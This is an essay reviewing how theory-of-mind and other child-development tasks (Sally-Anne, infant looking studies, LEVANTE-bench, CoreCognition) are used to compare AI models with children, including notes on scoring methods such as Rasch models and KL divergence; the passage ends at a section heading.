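1. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves.
2. Anne moves the marble to her own box.
3. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the belief question: where will Sally look for her marble?
4. The experimenter asks two control questions: where is the marble really, and where was it in the beginning?
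5. The experimenter repeats the story, but this time the marble ends up in the experimenter's pocket.

All 61 children answered both control questions correctly each time. On the belief question, 23 of 27 typically developing children (average age four years and five months) and 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome were right both times, but only 4 of 20 autistic children were. The other 16 autistic children pointed to where the marble really was, which in the second story was the pocket. Their correct answers to the control questions showed that they had followed the story and had not forgotten it.

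The control questions are just as useful with a language model. A model that always answers "basket" gets the belief question right, and the tester would discover the fixed answer only by asking where the marble really is.

Another useful control is a true-belief version of the story, such as the one described by Medical Xpress (2021), in which Maxi's mother comes in but leaves the chocolate where it is. Young children wrongly say that Maxi will look in the other box. The psychologist William Fabricius argues that they don't understand that memories last. They think that people who can't see an object don't know where it is and so will look in the wrong place, a rule that gives the right answer in the standard task. Fabricius concludes that children don't understand beliefs until six or seven, later than most psychologists think. Whatever the right age is, the true-belief version reverses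 the correct answer, so it can catch a model that predicts every absent character will be mistaken.

### The age pattern and a longer scale

*Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) combined 591 conditions from 178 studies. Children's accuracy rose from below chance to above chance during the preschool years. Zimmer reports that fewer than 20% of children aged two and a half answered correctly in this analysis, compared with about half of children a year older. The youngest children therefore chose the object's real location much more often than they would have by guessing.

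A group of children can average 50% because half are consistently right and half are consistently wrong. In the Sally-Anne study, only one child answered one story correctly and the other incorrectly. An AI model that scores 50% by answering at random resembles neither kind of child.

Wellman and colleagues concluded that children's understanding really does change with age. Other researchers had argued that three-year-olds fail only because the task is confusing. Some features of the task did affect scores, such as whether someone moved the object to trick its owner, but older children still did better across these variations and in different countries.

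A single task gives only one point on this path. In 2004, Henry Wellman and David Liu published a scale with five steps, which children usually pass in this order:

- Two people can want different things.
- Two people can believe different things.
- Someone who has not looked inside a container does not know what is in it.
- Someone can believe something false.
- Someone can feel one emotion and show another.

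A model could pass these steps in a different order, so each step needs its own score. LEVANTE-bench also has a theory-of-mind task, which allows direct comparison between models and children.

### The dispute over infants

Three-year-olds might understand false beliefs but be unable to handle the question. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon tested 15-month-olds without asking a question, by measuring how long they looked at an actor's actions. Zimmer describes the experiment. Infants watched the actor hide a toy in one of two boxes. The toy then moved to the other box, and the actor either saw the move or missed it. If the actor had missed it, infants looked longer when the actor reached into the box that now held the toy than when the actor reached into the empty one. Onishi and Baillargeon took this as evidence that infants are sensitive to beliefs.

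Other psychologists proposed simpler explanations. Infants may have learned that people search where they last saw something, or they may have reacted to new combinations of shape, colour and movement. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* also discusses accounts in which infants predict the actor's behaviour correctly without representing a belief.

The result has also been hard to repeat. Zimmer cites two failed replications of the 2005 experiment and five of an influential 2007 study by Southgate, Senju and Csibra, which measured whether 25-month-olds looked in advance at where a mistaken actor would reach. One of these, *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 infants and found no sign that they used an actor's beliefs to anticipate actions. Of the infants who remained after other exclusions, only 54%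 correctly anticipated the action in a practice trial where nobody was mistaken, so the method may not have measured anticipation well enough to test whether infants understand beliefs.

ManyBabies, an international group of laboratories, started with an easier question. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, tested whether people's eye movements distinguish between an agent who knows something and one who doesn't. The eye movements of 703 adults showed this distinction, but those of 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months did not. In pilot studies, toddlers had looked ahead to an agent's goal, so they could anticipate simple actions. The team included Baillargeon as well as researchers who had failed to replicate the earlier findings, so the result is hard to attribute to one side's preferences. But the study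 did not test false beliefs, and it leaves open whether the toddlers lacked the ability or just didn't show it.

Research on helping has followed a similar course. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) describes a 2007 experiment in which a puppet tried to climb a hill while one character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Infants of six and ten months tended to reach for the helper. Critics replied that infants simply liked whichever character they saw with the climber's bouncing. Hamlin responded with experiments that set bouncing against social cues, and argued that infants' preference depended on the climber looking towards its goal.

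ManyBabies then ran a large replication, *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), which did not reproduce the preference. But a later study, *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, found that infants looked more at helpers. It suggests that the results may differ because looking is a more sensitive measure than reaching, or because the later study's scenario, which involved a ball instead of a hill, produces a larger effect.

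### What an uncertain human result means for an AI test

If researchers don't know whether 15-month-olds understand false beliefs, they can't say whether a model performs above or below that age level. They can still use the task, because a model that treats knowledgeable and ignorant agents alike has failed even if toddlers do too. Adults can provide the human baseline, as they did for ManyBabies. The preschool task is much safer for comparing a model with children of a particular age.

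*BabyReasoningBench* includes a text version of the 2005 infant experiment along with several tasks for older children. Its two small models, trained on about 10 million and 100 million words, answered 9 and 10 of the 11 infant-task questions correctly, and each got 7 on the Sally-Anne questions. These scores are weak evidence that the models have an infant's implicit understanding but not a four-year-old's explicit understanding. A model with a true accuracy of 64% would get at least 9 out of 11 about one time in six. Both tasks also required the models to choose between written answers, so they did not preserve the difference between looking and speaking.

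### Tests that show agents moving

Children's understanding of goals is easier to test without words. Zimmer describes an experiment in which 11-month-olds watched a hand repeatedly grasp one of two objects. The experimenters then swapped the objects' positions, and the infants expected the hand to go to the same object in its new place. This finding is uncertain, because a later study found that children aged one to three were more likely to expect the hand to follow its old path.

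Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, turned experiments of this kind into a test for AI. Each episode shows a model eight scenes of an agent's behaviour and then a test scene. The model has to judge whether the test scene is plausible, and a paired episode provides the comparison. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) lists the expectations that its five sets of tasks cover:

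- Agents take efficient routes to their goals.
- Agents go for objects they have gone for before.
- Different agents can prefer different objects.
- Agents choose a goal they can reach over one they can't.
- Agents take intermediate steps to reach a goal.

Deep-learning models failed the test in 2021. A 2022 paper presented a different kind of model as a solution, one that treats an agent's preferences as hidden causes and infers them from its behaviour. In an invented example, an agent goes to a red object in each of eight scenes. It may prefer red and choose it 95% of the time, or have no preference and choose it 50% of the time. If these two hypotheses start out equally likely, the first ends up with a probability of 0.994. The model then gives red a probability of about 0.95 in the test scene. Surprise, measured as −log p, is 0.05 if the agent chooses red and 2.94 if it doesn't.

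But if the red object was on the left in every scene, "prefers red" and "goes left" fit the evidence equally well. The only way to choose between them is to assume beforehand that agents care more about objects than directions. If a model with that assumption built in succeeds, its success doesn't show that a system could learn the assumption from video.

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes a related test from 2021, AGENT, which checks whether a model can apply the same principle in a new setting. For example, a model may learn from scenes in which an agent saves effort by crossing a bridge over a pit, and then have to judge scenes in which the agent goes through a hole in a wall.

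### Language models and altered stories up to 2024

Language models without video input can't watch such scenes, so most researchers tested them with written stories. Hu and colleagues review the debate that followed. Michal Kosinski gave 11 language models stories about moved objects and misleading labels. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds solve. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged on its own in language models or the classic tasks don't really measure it in people.

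In 2023, Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to the stories could make the models fail. In one of the original stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside and reads the label. GPT-3.5 and several other models correctly predicted that she would think the bag contained chocolate. But when Ullman made the bag transparent, models that had passed the original gave the same answer.

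Strachan and colleagues published a broader set of tests in 2024. GPT-4 performed at or above human level on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. The researchers also tested people on altered stories. People did worse on these than on the originals, and the models did significantly worse still. The changes were therefore less trivial than Ullman had assumed, but their difficulty for people does not fully explain the models' poorer results.

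### One story in four versions

The popcorn story can show whether a model tracks Sam's beliefs, but only if a tester uses several versions. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) discusses one in which a friend Sam trusts has told her what is really in the bag. The last row of the table adds an invented version in which the friend is wrong.

| Version | Sam's belief | A model that repeats the label | A model that reports the real contents | A model that assumes anyone who can't see inside is wrong |
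|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque bag | Chocolate | Chocolate | Popcorn | Chocolate |
| Transparent bag | Popcorn | Chocolate | Popcorn | Popcorn |
| Opaque bag, trusted friend says popcorn | Popcorn | Chocolate | Popcorn | Chocolate |
| Opaque bag, trusted friend wrongly says peanuts | Peanuts | Chocolate | Popcorn | Chocolate or peanuts |

Two of the three simpler methods pass the original story. Two also pass the transparent version, including the one that reports the real contents and ignores Sam. Only the rule about seeing inside passes both, so scoring the two versions as a pair eliminates the other methods. The version in which a friend correctly says "popcorn" eliminates that rule too.

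In the last version, the right answer differs from both the label and the contents. The friend should speak before Sam reads the label, because otherwise a model could succeed by repeating the last food mentioned. The tester should also ask what is really in the bag to check that the model has followed the story.

### What a right or wrong answer shows

Hu and colleagues argue that researchers disagree partly because they mean different things by "having" theory of mind. Some mean giving the same answers as people, and others mean reaching those answers by the same mental process. Hu and colleagues imagine an engineer who programs a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass a well-known test of whether an animal recognises itself in a mirror, but it would not recognise itself. The test could still be a good one for children. Kosinski's conclusion therefore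 leaves out a third possibility, that the false-belief task measures theory of mind in people but a machine passes it in some other way.

Models may also pass these tests because of what they have already learned. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model may say that Anne will look in the kitchen because forks are usually there. Companies can also train a model on the stories it has failed. Hu and colleagues call this "training away", and compare it to adding the answer to each missed problem to a list without learning to multiply. They recommend testing open models, which developers can't change between tests.

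Failures can mislead too, because a model may not understand what transparency implies or may read too much into the wording. Suppose the transparent-bag story also said that Sam can't smell or taste the popcorn. Anyone watching the scene would take this for granted, but a reader may wonder why the writer mentioned it and conclude that Sam can rely only on the label. Hu and colleagues therefore want testers to state each task's auxiliary demands, add controls for them and measure how well people do on the same tasks.

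They prefer tests of the underlying process to tests that compare answers. That is a sensible aim for science, but outsiders can't inspect the workings of most commercial models. Stories with reversed answers are a practical compromise. They rule out particular shortcuts, though they don't establish that the model reasons as people do.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, do much better than the models of 2023. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, a Claude model, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, all of which newer models have since replaced. All four got full marks on three Sally-Anne stories. Grok-3-mini made the only mistake on three harder stories about what one character thinks another believes.

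De Haan and colleagues then wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes, so that the models could not have memorised the answers. On seven of these, with two questions each, Claude scored 10 out of 14 with reasoning turned on and 7 with it turned off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and writes "nike shoes" on the label himself. Without reasoning, Claude said Jake would believe the label, then corrected itself when asked why. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps models use their existing abilities more reliably.

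Almost every model failed two stories. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu returns to the room, he should see the flower on the suitcase, but every model predicted that he would look on the chest. In the other, the flower moves from a transparent bag of water to an aquarium, and only GPT-5 got any credit, with half marks. In its reasoning, Claude described the suitcase story as a classic false-belief task, which looks like pattern matching. De Haan and colleagues think the real difficulty is that the models can't picture the scene.

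The wording may also have contributed to the errors. The story says that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and the question of where he will "look for" the flower suggests that he hasn't seen it. De Haan and colleagues did not report how people answered. All four reasoning models were correct or nearly correct about what Jake would believe about a see-through shoe box, but that story states that you can see what is inside. A useful next test would add that Adu can see the top of the suitcase from the door. If the models then succeeded, their trouble would be working out what is visible, not reasoning about beliefs.

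Larger tests show another weakness. De Haan and colleagues reproduce Kim and colleagues' 2025 results, including scores on ParaphrasedToMi, a set of reworded stories similar to Sally-Anne.

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% | 68% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64% |
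| DeepSeek R1 | 77% | 59.5% | 68.3% |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini got nearly all the false-belief questions right but did much worse on true beliefs, so its average stayed the same. It began to answer like the children who think Maxi must be wrong if he was absent. However, o1's true-belief score rose from 37% at low effort to 49% at high effort. If the test had covered only false beliefs, o1-preview would have looked perfect.

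### Stating a belief, predicting an action and using the belief

A model may identify what someone believes but fail to predict what they will do, or predict it correctly but ignore the belief when interacting with them. Children can also show an understanding of belief in one kind of response but not another. *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?* reviews a study in which children's looks and actions tended to match a character's belief while their spoken answers did not. But 24 of 47 children moved a mat to the box that actually held the object in both the false-belief and true-belief stories.

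Models have done best at stating beliefs. On MMToM-QA, which describes people moving around a home, o1-preview correctly answered 96% of questions about the person's beliefs but only 51% of those about their goal. Every other model that de Haan and colleagues list also did worse on goals. These results seem to reverse the order on Wellman and Liu's scale, where understanding what people want comes first, but the goal questions were much harder than recognising that two people like different foods. The models had to infer the goal from the person's behaviour, with letters in place of the names of objects and rooms.

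The evidence on whether models can predict actions is mixed. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 kept track of beliefs but struggled to predict what people would do as a result. But o1-preview scored 98.3% on BigToM, a set of stories that links what characters see, believe and want to what they do. In the stories about Adu, models were asked both where he thinks the flower is and where he will look, and each model got the same score on both questions. In another story, Jake reaches a road sign but can't read. GPT-5 correctly answered whether he was relieved but got no credit for its answer about which way he would turn. One question is far too little evidence to establish a general gap, but it shows why a test should cover both mental states and actions.

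There is much less evidence that models use other people's beliefs in an interaction. FANToM comes closest to testing this, but models only read conversations in which some people miss part of what the others say, then answer questions about what they read. A model gets credit for a conversation only if it answers every question about it correctly. In 2025, o1-preview did this for 44.4% of conversations, DeepSeek R1 for 37.9% and GPT-4o for 11.1%. Like pair scoring, this rule penalizes occasional mistakes heavily.

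According to Zimmer, studies have found that one-year-olds help an adult who doesn't know something but not one who does. A direct test of a model could borrow from these studies. A tester could have a model and a person share a set of files, and move one file either while the person is watching or while they are away. The person then says they are about to open it. The model should mention the new location if the person missed the move, but doesn't need to if they saw it. Nobody would ask the model what the person believes. A model that announced every move would still be helpful, but this would give no evidence that it keeps track of what the person knows.

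## Comparing a model's results with those of children at different ages

An AI model and a child can get the same number of questions right on a test and still find different questions easy. Psychologists who test children often estimate how hard each question is as well as how able each child is. The simplest formula for this is the Rasch model, which gives the probability that someone with ability θ correctly answers an item with difficulty δ:

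P(correct) = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

The Rasch model puts ability and difficulty on the same scale, and someone whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. A child with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of passing an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of passing an item of difficulty 2. An AI model might have the reverse pattern, with a 27% chance on the easier item and a 73% chance on the harder one. If both took 100 items of each kind, each would get about 100 of the 200 right, and equal totals would give them the same ability estimate.

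| | Easy items right | Hard items right | Expected total | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 73 | 27 | 100 | 1 |
| AI model | 27 | 73 | 100 | 1 |

The estimates are the same because the Rasch ability estimate depends only on the total score when everyone takes the same items. The formula assumes that items have the same order of difficulty for everyone. The AI model breaks this assumption, so its estimated ability of 1 is almost useless for predicting which items it will pass. A tester can catch the problem by comparing the answers with the formula's predictions. A child with an ability of 1 would be expected to get 73 of the 100 easy items right and would practically never get only 27, which is about ten standard deviations lower.

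### Three ways to compare answers

LEVANTE-bench, the test that Tan and colleagues published in June 2026, compares models with children in three ways:

- **Tasks:** Do models do best on the tasks that children find easiest?
- **Items:** Within a task, do models fail the items that children find hard?
- **Errors:** On a given item, do models choose the same wrong answers as children?

Correlations are enough for tasks and items. For errors, Tan and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of proportions is from another:

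D = Σ d × ln(d / m)

Here *d* is the proportion of children who chose an option, *m* is the proportion of the model's answers that were that option, and the sum covers all the options. D is zero if the proportions are identical. The table shows an invented item with one correct answer and three wrong ones. B is the wrong answer children choose most often.

| | Correct | Wrong: B | Wrong: C | Wrong: D | Divergence from children |
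|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 60% | 30% | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Model with different errors | 60% | 5% | 5% | 30% | 0.45 |
| Model that guesses | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.42 |
| Model that is always right | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.1 |

The measure detects a difference that accuracy misses, since the first model is right as often as the children. But a random guesser also scores as slightly closer to children than that model does. The perfect model's score of 10.1 depends almost entirely on the trillionth that Tan and colleagues added to each proportion, because the divergence would otherwise be infinite when a model never picks an option. Adding 0.01 instead would lower the score to about 0.9. They ran each model at least ten times per item, but a model that picks an option 5% of the time still has about a 60% chance of never picking it in ten runs. I would therefore trust broad patterns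 in these figures more than their exact size.

A model can also share one kind of error with people and differ in another. *CogBattery* (2026) gave language models a memory task in which they had to spot items that matched the one a set number of steps earlier. Near-matches misled the models, as they mislead people. But the models' false-alarm rate on ordinary items was about 26 percentage points higher than the human rate.

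### LEVANTE-bench

LEVANTE, the Learning Variability Network Exchange, is an international project that gives children a shared set of tasks. The benchmark uses 309,108 answers from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12. Of these children, 1,020 took the tests at school in Colombia, 339 at home in Germany, and 188 in a laboratory in Canada.

The LEVANTE software chooses items to suit each child, so the percentage of correct answers would make a seven-year-old with easy items look as able as an eleven-year-old with hard ones. Tan and colleagues instead used estimates of each child's ability and each item's difficulty to predict how each child would have done on every item. Their scoring formulas also allowed for lucky guesses. When comparing errors, they grouped children by ability, because only the more able children saw the hardest items.

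They tested 19 open models with 256 million to 38 billion parameters, from the Gemma 4, InternVL 3.5, Qwen 3.5, SmolVLM 2 and TinyLLaVA families. They also tested three commercial models, GPT-5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

| Task | What the child or model does | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Matches a word to one of four pictures | Well |
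| Sentence understanding | Matches a sentence to one of four pictures | Well |
| Mathematics | Identifies and compares numbers, does arithmetic, works with fractions | Well |
| Theory of mind | Answers questions about characters' beliefs and emotions | About equally well on reality, emotion and false-belief questions, unlike children |
| Matrix reasoning | Chooses the missing part of a three-by-three pattern | Poorly, even the commercial models |
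| Mental rotation | Tells a rotated shape from its mirror image | Near chance, every model |

Larger models were generally more accurate, and their strengths and weaknesses across tasks were more like children's. But even the commercial models resembled the children less than two random halves of the children resembled each other. The models' high vocabulary scores and very low mental rotation scores seemed to account for this gap. However, six tasks are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. If they were a random sample of possible tasks, a correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9.

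The correlation between which items were hard for children and which were hard for models was mostly positive but weak. In mathematics, children did comparatively well on addition and missing numbers and badly on multiplication and fractions, while models had the most trouble counting objects in a picture. These results are relative to each group's own average, so models weren't necessarily bad at addition. But if a model and a group of children had the same average in mathematics, it would hide something close to the reversed pattern in the Rasch example.

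The results for mental rotation are harder to interpret. Children found flat shapes easier than three-dimensional ones, and models had the opposite pattern, but the models' scores were near chance, so the difference may be noise. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported results from a different rotation test. GPT-5 got 91% of the two-dimensional items right, about the same as people, but only 30% of the three-dimensional ones, compared with 79% for people and 25% for guessing. So some models could already do mental rotation with flat shapes in 2025, at least in that test's format.

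In mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the smallest models answered most like less able children, and the larger models answered most like more able children. Tan and colleagues found the same in DevBench, their earlier test of how children and models understand words and sentences. Small models may reason like young children, but the answers could also be similar because small models and less able children guess more often. Comparing only the wrong answers would help to separate these explanations, because guessers spread their errors evenly across the wrong options, while those who share a misconception choose the same one.

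The measure can also mislead on mental rotation. The divergence between models and children was low for all ability groups, but the task has only two options, so even a model that guesses can have a low divergence. If 60% of children get an item right and a model guesses, the divergence is just 0.02.

Models that score better don't necessarily answer more like people. *CogGym* (2026) measured how much of the variation in people's average responses models could account for across many experiments. On text, GPT-4o, from 2024, accounted for 52% and the much newer GPT-5.2 for 51%, compared with 93% for a human reference. On images, GPT-4o accounted for 30% and GPT-5.2 for 47%, compared with 95% for a human reference.

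### CoreCognition and its retest

CoreCognition, from which Li and colleagues took the pictures for Concept Hacking, covers a wider range of abilities. Its 1,503 questions test 12 abilities, from recognising where one object ends to working out how to use a tool. Li and colleagues grouped these into three of Piaget's stages and gave each of the 230 models 11 different prompts. They reported three main results in 2025:

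- Models did worse on abilities that they class as developing early than on those they class as late.
- Scores on some early abilities, such as object permanence, had only weak correlations with scores on most later ones.
- Larger models improved less on seven of the nine early and middle abilities than on the late ones, and got worse at perspective-taking.

The best model in Cai and colleagues' main comparison was OpenAI's o1, which averaged 74.9%. When they repeated the test with newer models, GPT-5 scored 84.4%. The table gives some of the results.

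| Ability | Stage | Guessing | People | GPT-4o (2024) | o1 (2024) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | Early | 40.0% | 88.1% | 52.9% | 57.0% | 70.0% |
| Intuitive physics | Middle | 48.3% | 91.5% | 58.8% | 75.5% | 75.8% |
| Perspective-taking | Middle | 40.1% | 92.0% | 43.1% | 55.2% | 80.0% |
| Conservation | Middle | 48.4% | 88.9% | 70.0% | 78.4% | 96.3% |
| Understanding what others want | Late | 26.7% | 82.0% | 85.2% | 87.5% | 85.2% |
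| Tool use | Late | 22.4% | 91.9% | 96.9% | 98.2% | 99.6% |
| All 12 abilities | | 37.7% | 87.0% | 69.3% | 74.9% | 84.4% |

GPT-5 had nearly closed the overall gap with people, but it was still 12 to 18 points behind on permanence, intuitive physics and perspective-taking. Its average looks better because it beat people on other abilities, including conservation and tool use. Differences in chance level also matter. If guessing gets 40%, a model that scores 70% is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, whereas people are 80% of the way there. The permanence results in the retest also seem to be based on only 40 answers per model, judging by the steps between models' scores, so GPT-5's true score could easily be 14 points higher or lower.

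The retest undermines the idea that this kind of model can't acquire abilities that children develop early. GPT-4o scored barely above chance on perspective-taking, while GPT-5 was right four times out of five. The finding about size may still hold, because the companies changed much more than the number of parameters. GPT-5 is no longer a current model, so these gaps may have narrowed further.

Individual scores also warrant caution. Li and colleagues and Cai and colleagues report similar perspective-taking scores for the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B (28.9% and 28.4%). But for InternVL3-78B, another open model, one study reports 70.8% and the other 31.9%. A difference that large must come from the procedure or the reporting, and it is larger than most of the differences between models that researchers try to explain.

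The contrast between early and late abilities depends partly on how each ability is classified. Li and colleagues place understanding what others want in the last stage, although the infant studies of goals described earlier suggest that it may begin much sooner. Classing it as early would weaken the contrast, because models do well on it. The "human" scores come from 20 people recruited online, not from children of different ages, so they can't show which abilities develop first.

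The weak correlations are also less clear evidence than they seem. If most models are close to chance on permanence, their scores differ mainly by luck, and such differences can't correlate strongly with anything. Li and colleagues also found that scores on most of the 12 abilities, including early ones, strongly predicted scores on other AI tests, which is evidence against the idea that models' complex abilities are unrelated to their simple ones. Correlations between finished models also don't show which abilities depend on which during learning.

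*Development of Cognitive Intelligence in Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) makes the related point that a model may match adults at the end of training without having developed as children do, so researchers also need to test it at intervals during training. Tan and colleagues wanted to do this for models that take images but knew of no prominent model family whose developers had released versions saved during training.

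### Why another study found similar structures

In contrast, *Profiles of Mind* (2026), by psychologist Andreas Demetriou and colleagues, compares ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek with people and concludes that the structure of mental processes is "highly similar" in humans and models. An earlier version of the study, *Species of Mind* (Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues, 2025), reported a similar result.

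The main test has 85 items on mathematical, causal, spatial, verbal and categorical reasoning, at five levels of difficulty. ChatGPT 5.0 scored 90.4%, Gemini 87.9%, Grok 78.0% and DeepSeek 66.1%. Fifteen-year-olds averaged 45.9%, 18-year-olds 56.5% and university students 69.6%. Both models and people did worse at the higher levels, and three of the models failed the puzzles with two interleaved number series that most people also failed.

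To compare structures, the researchers needed to know how performance in one domain related to performance in another, and four models were too few for that, so they simulated 300. They drew each simulated model's scores from bell curves centred on a real model's results, then added a common factor that raised or lowered all of its scores together. They fitted a statistical model to the simulated scores and found a general factor like the one in people. I don't think this is good evidence of a shared structure, because the researchers had built the common factor into the simulation. If the 2026 conclusion is based on the same simulation, it has the same problem.

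Another figure in the earlier version doesn't match the averages printed there. The researchers asked models and people to rate their own abilities and reported a correlation of about 0.92 between the two patterns of ratings, but the averages give a correlation of about −0.15. The models rated their visual and spatial ability lowest, while people rated theirs second highest.

The two research groups also used different kinds of test. Demetriou and colleagues drew on tests for school pupils and students, with a lot of verbal and mathematical reasoning. Li and colleagues used pictures and videos to test abilities that infants and young children develop. Models will tend to resemble able students when a study's tasks are mostly verbal and to appear to lack basic abilities when the tasks are mostly visual.

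"Structure" can also mean several things. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac) reported that models' abilities are related to one another, as people's are. But this pattern would appear even if each ability worked quite differently in models and people, because large models are usually better than small ones at most tasks. *CogBattery* found that models' scores shared a dimension related to size, but that larger models were not consistently closer to people. Grouping its tasks by the ability they were meant to measure predicted models' scores no better than grouping them at random.

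The models show visual weaknesses across the studies. Demetriou and colleagues gave them puzzles in which every row and column of a grid must contain one square, one triangle, one circle and one cross. Eight-year-olds do very well on these. When first given the puzzles as pictures, ChatGPT and Grok did very badly, and Gemini and DeepSeek answered that the puzzles were unsolvable. When the researchers presented the puzzles in a more accessible form, such as a verbal description of each cell, ChatGPT and Gemini solved all of them, which put them above the eight-year-olds, but Grok still did worse than the children.

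### Why "like a three-year-old" misleads

An age equivalent is the age at which the average child gets a particular score. It sounds easier to understand than a percentage, and some tests of AI aim for something similar. *CogLM*, by Wang, Yuan and colleagues, uses 1,220 questions on 10 abilities to assess the "cognitive levels" of language models, based on Piaget's theory. But a single level makes sense only if a model's abilities rise together roughly as children's do, so it can't describe a model that gets full marks in mathematics and guesses at mental rotation.

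The age-equivalent scale is also uneven, because children improve at different speeds at different ages. In an invented example, the average ability on a Rasch scale is −1 at age five, 0 at six, 0.6 at seven, 1.0 at eight, 1.2 at nine and 1.3 at ten. A model with an estimated ability of −0.5, give or take 0.3, would have an age equivalent between about five and six. With an estimate of 1.0 and the same margin of error, its age equivalent could be anywhere from just over seven to ten. A model whose age equivalent rises from eight to ten might therefore not have improved.

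Children of the same age also differ in their scores, so the average score for five-year-olds is normal for some four- and six-year-olds. The comparison can only cover the ages of the children who took the test. LEVANTE-bench has no data from children under five, so its results can't show that a model performs like a three-year-old.

Language models can also imitate children, which complicates these comparisons. Dolan (2024), in *Advanced AI can mimic human development stages, study finds*, reported on research in which models simulated children's language and understanding, including on theory-of-mind tasks. If a prompt describes the test as one for small children, a childish answer may be an imitation of a child rather than the limit of the model's own ability.

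A more informative report would give, for each task, the model's results, the kinds of item it failed, and the age range of children with similar scores.

### Choosing the children, the language and the baseline

The children in a comparison need to have taken all the tasks, or at least come from the same population. If a tester compares a model's vocabulary with that of a broad sample of children and its mathematics with that of children at a selective school, the model will look worse at mathematics even if it is equally good at both. LEVANTE-bench largely avoids this problem by drawing all six tasks from one project, although not every child in Colombia did every task. Colombian children also make up about two-thirds of the sample, so its averages represent German and Canadian children less well.

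Those proportions matter because culture and schooling affect when children learn things such as fractions. But Tan and colleagues caution against using LEVANTE to compare abilities between countries, since the projects recruited and tested children differently. For example, a German child tested at home may have had help or distractions that a Canadian child tested in a laboratory didn't.

The language of a test can affect models' scores too. The models' English scores correlated closely with their German and Spanish scores, but many models did worse on vocabulary in those languages, and some did worse on mathematics. The instructions may account for part of this, because Tan and colleagues translated them by machine, while professionals had translated the test items. A model's profile in Spanish might therefore show a weakness that its English profile doesn't.

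Models with very limited training need tests with different words. Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, point out that DevBench and similar tests have few items and may use words that were absent from a model's training on infants' head-camera videos. Their alternative, Machine-DevBench, has more than 3,700 trials and takes its words, both common and rare, from the model's training data. This is fairer to the model, but each model may get different words, which makes it harder to compare models with a fixed group of children.

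Ceiling effects become a bigger problem as models improve. They occur when a test is too easy to separate those who take it. GPT-5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every mathematics item in the item comparison right, so Tan and colleagues couldn't calculate whether the items that were harder for children were also harder for these models. All four models got full marks on Demetriou and colleagues' test of spotting errors in Greek sentences, but children approach full marks at about seven, so the models' ability on this task could match a seven-year-old's or a professional editor's.

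Adult baselines avoid some of these problems, but they change the result. On Demetriou and colleagues' main test, ChatGPT scored 44 points higher than 15-year-olds and 21 points higher than university students, while DeepSeek scored higher than 18-year-olds but lower than the students. Adult baselines can also be surprisingly low. Human participants in CoreCognition scored only 71.9% on questions about how categories contain one another, so GPT-5's 83.8% counts as better than human. If some participants misread questions or didn't try very hard, as can happen with paid online work, the low baseline explains part of GPT-5's apparent strength.

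## Finding the cause of a weakness and testing whether it lasts

In LEVANTE-bench, every model scored close to chance when asked to tell a rotated shape from its mirror image. Several causes could produce the same score. The models may lack a basic understanding of objects in space, or they may have missed what children learn by turning objects over in their hands. They may not see the shapes clearly, or their training may have included too few pictures of this kind.

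The cause of a weakness affects how long it is likely to last. A company can fix a shortage of training data in its next model, but a flaw in how models learn might persist for years. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to vary one thing at a time and see whether the score changes.

### Missing core knowledge

Luo and colleagues argue that models fail at tasks people find easy, and are unreliable on complex ones, because they lack the simple abilities described earlier. They argue that making models larger doesn't supply this core knowledge. But they don't think the design of current models prevents them from learning it, and they propose teaching it with large amounts of synthetic training data.

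Researchers could test Luo and colleagues' proposal by giving two copies of a model the same amount of extra training, one on core abilities such as tracking hidden objects and the other on unrelated material. If the proposal is right, the first copy should also get better at complex tasks it never practised, such as physics problems with altered details. If it gets better only at tracking hidden objects, the model probably just lacked practice at that task.

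The evidence so far is less direct. GPT-5 did far better than GPT-4o on CoreCognition's perspective-taking questions. Either GPT-5 picked up some core knowledge during training, or a model can answer those questions without that knowledge.

### Missing exploration and causal learning

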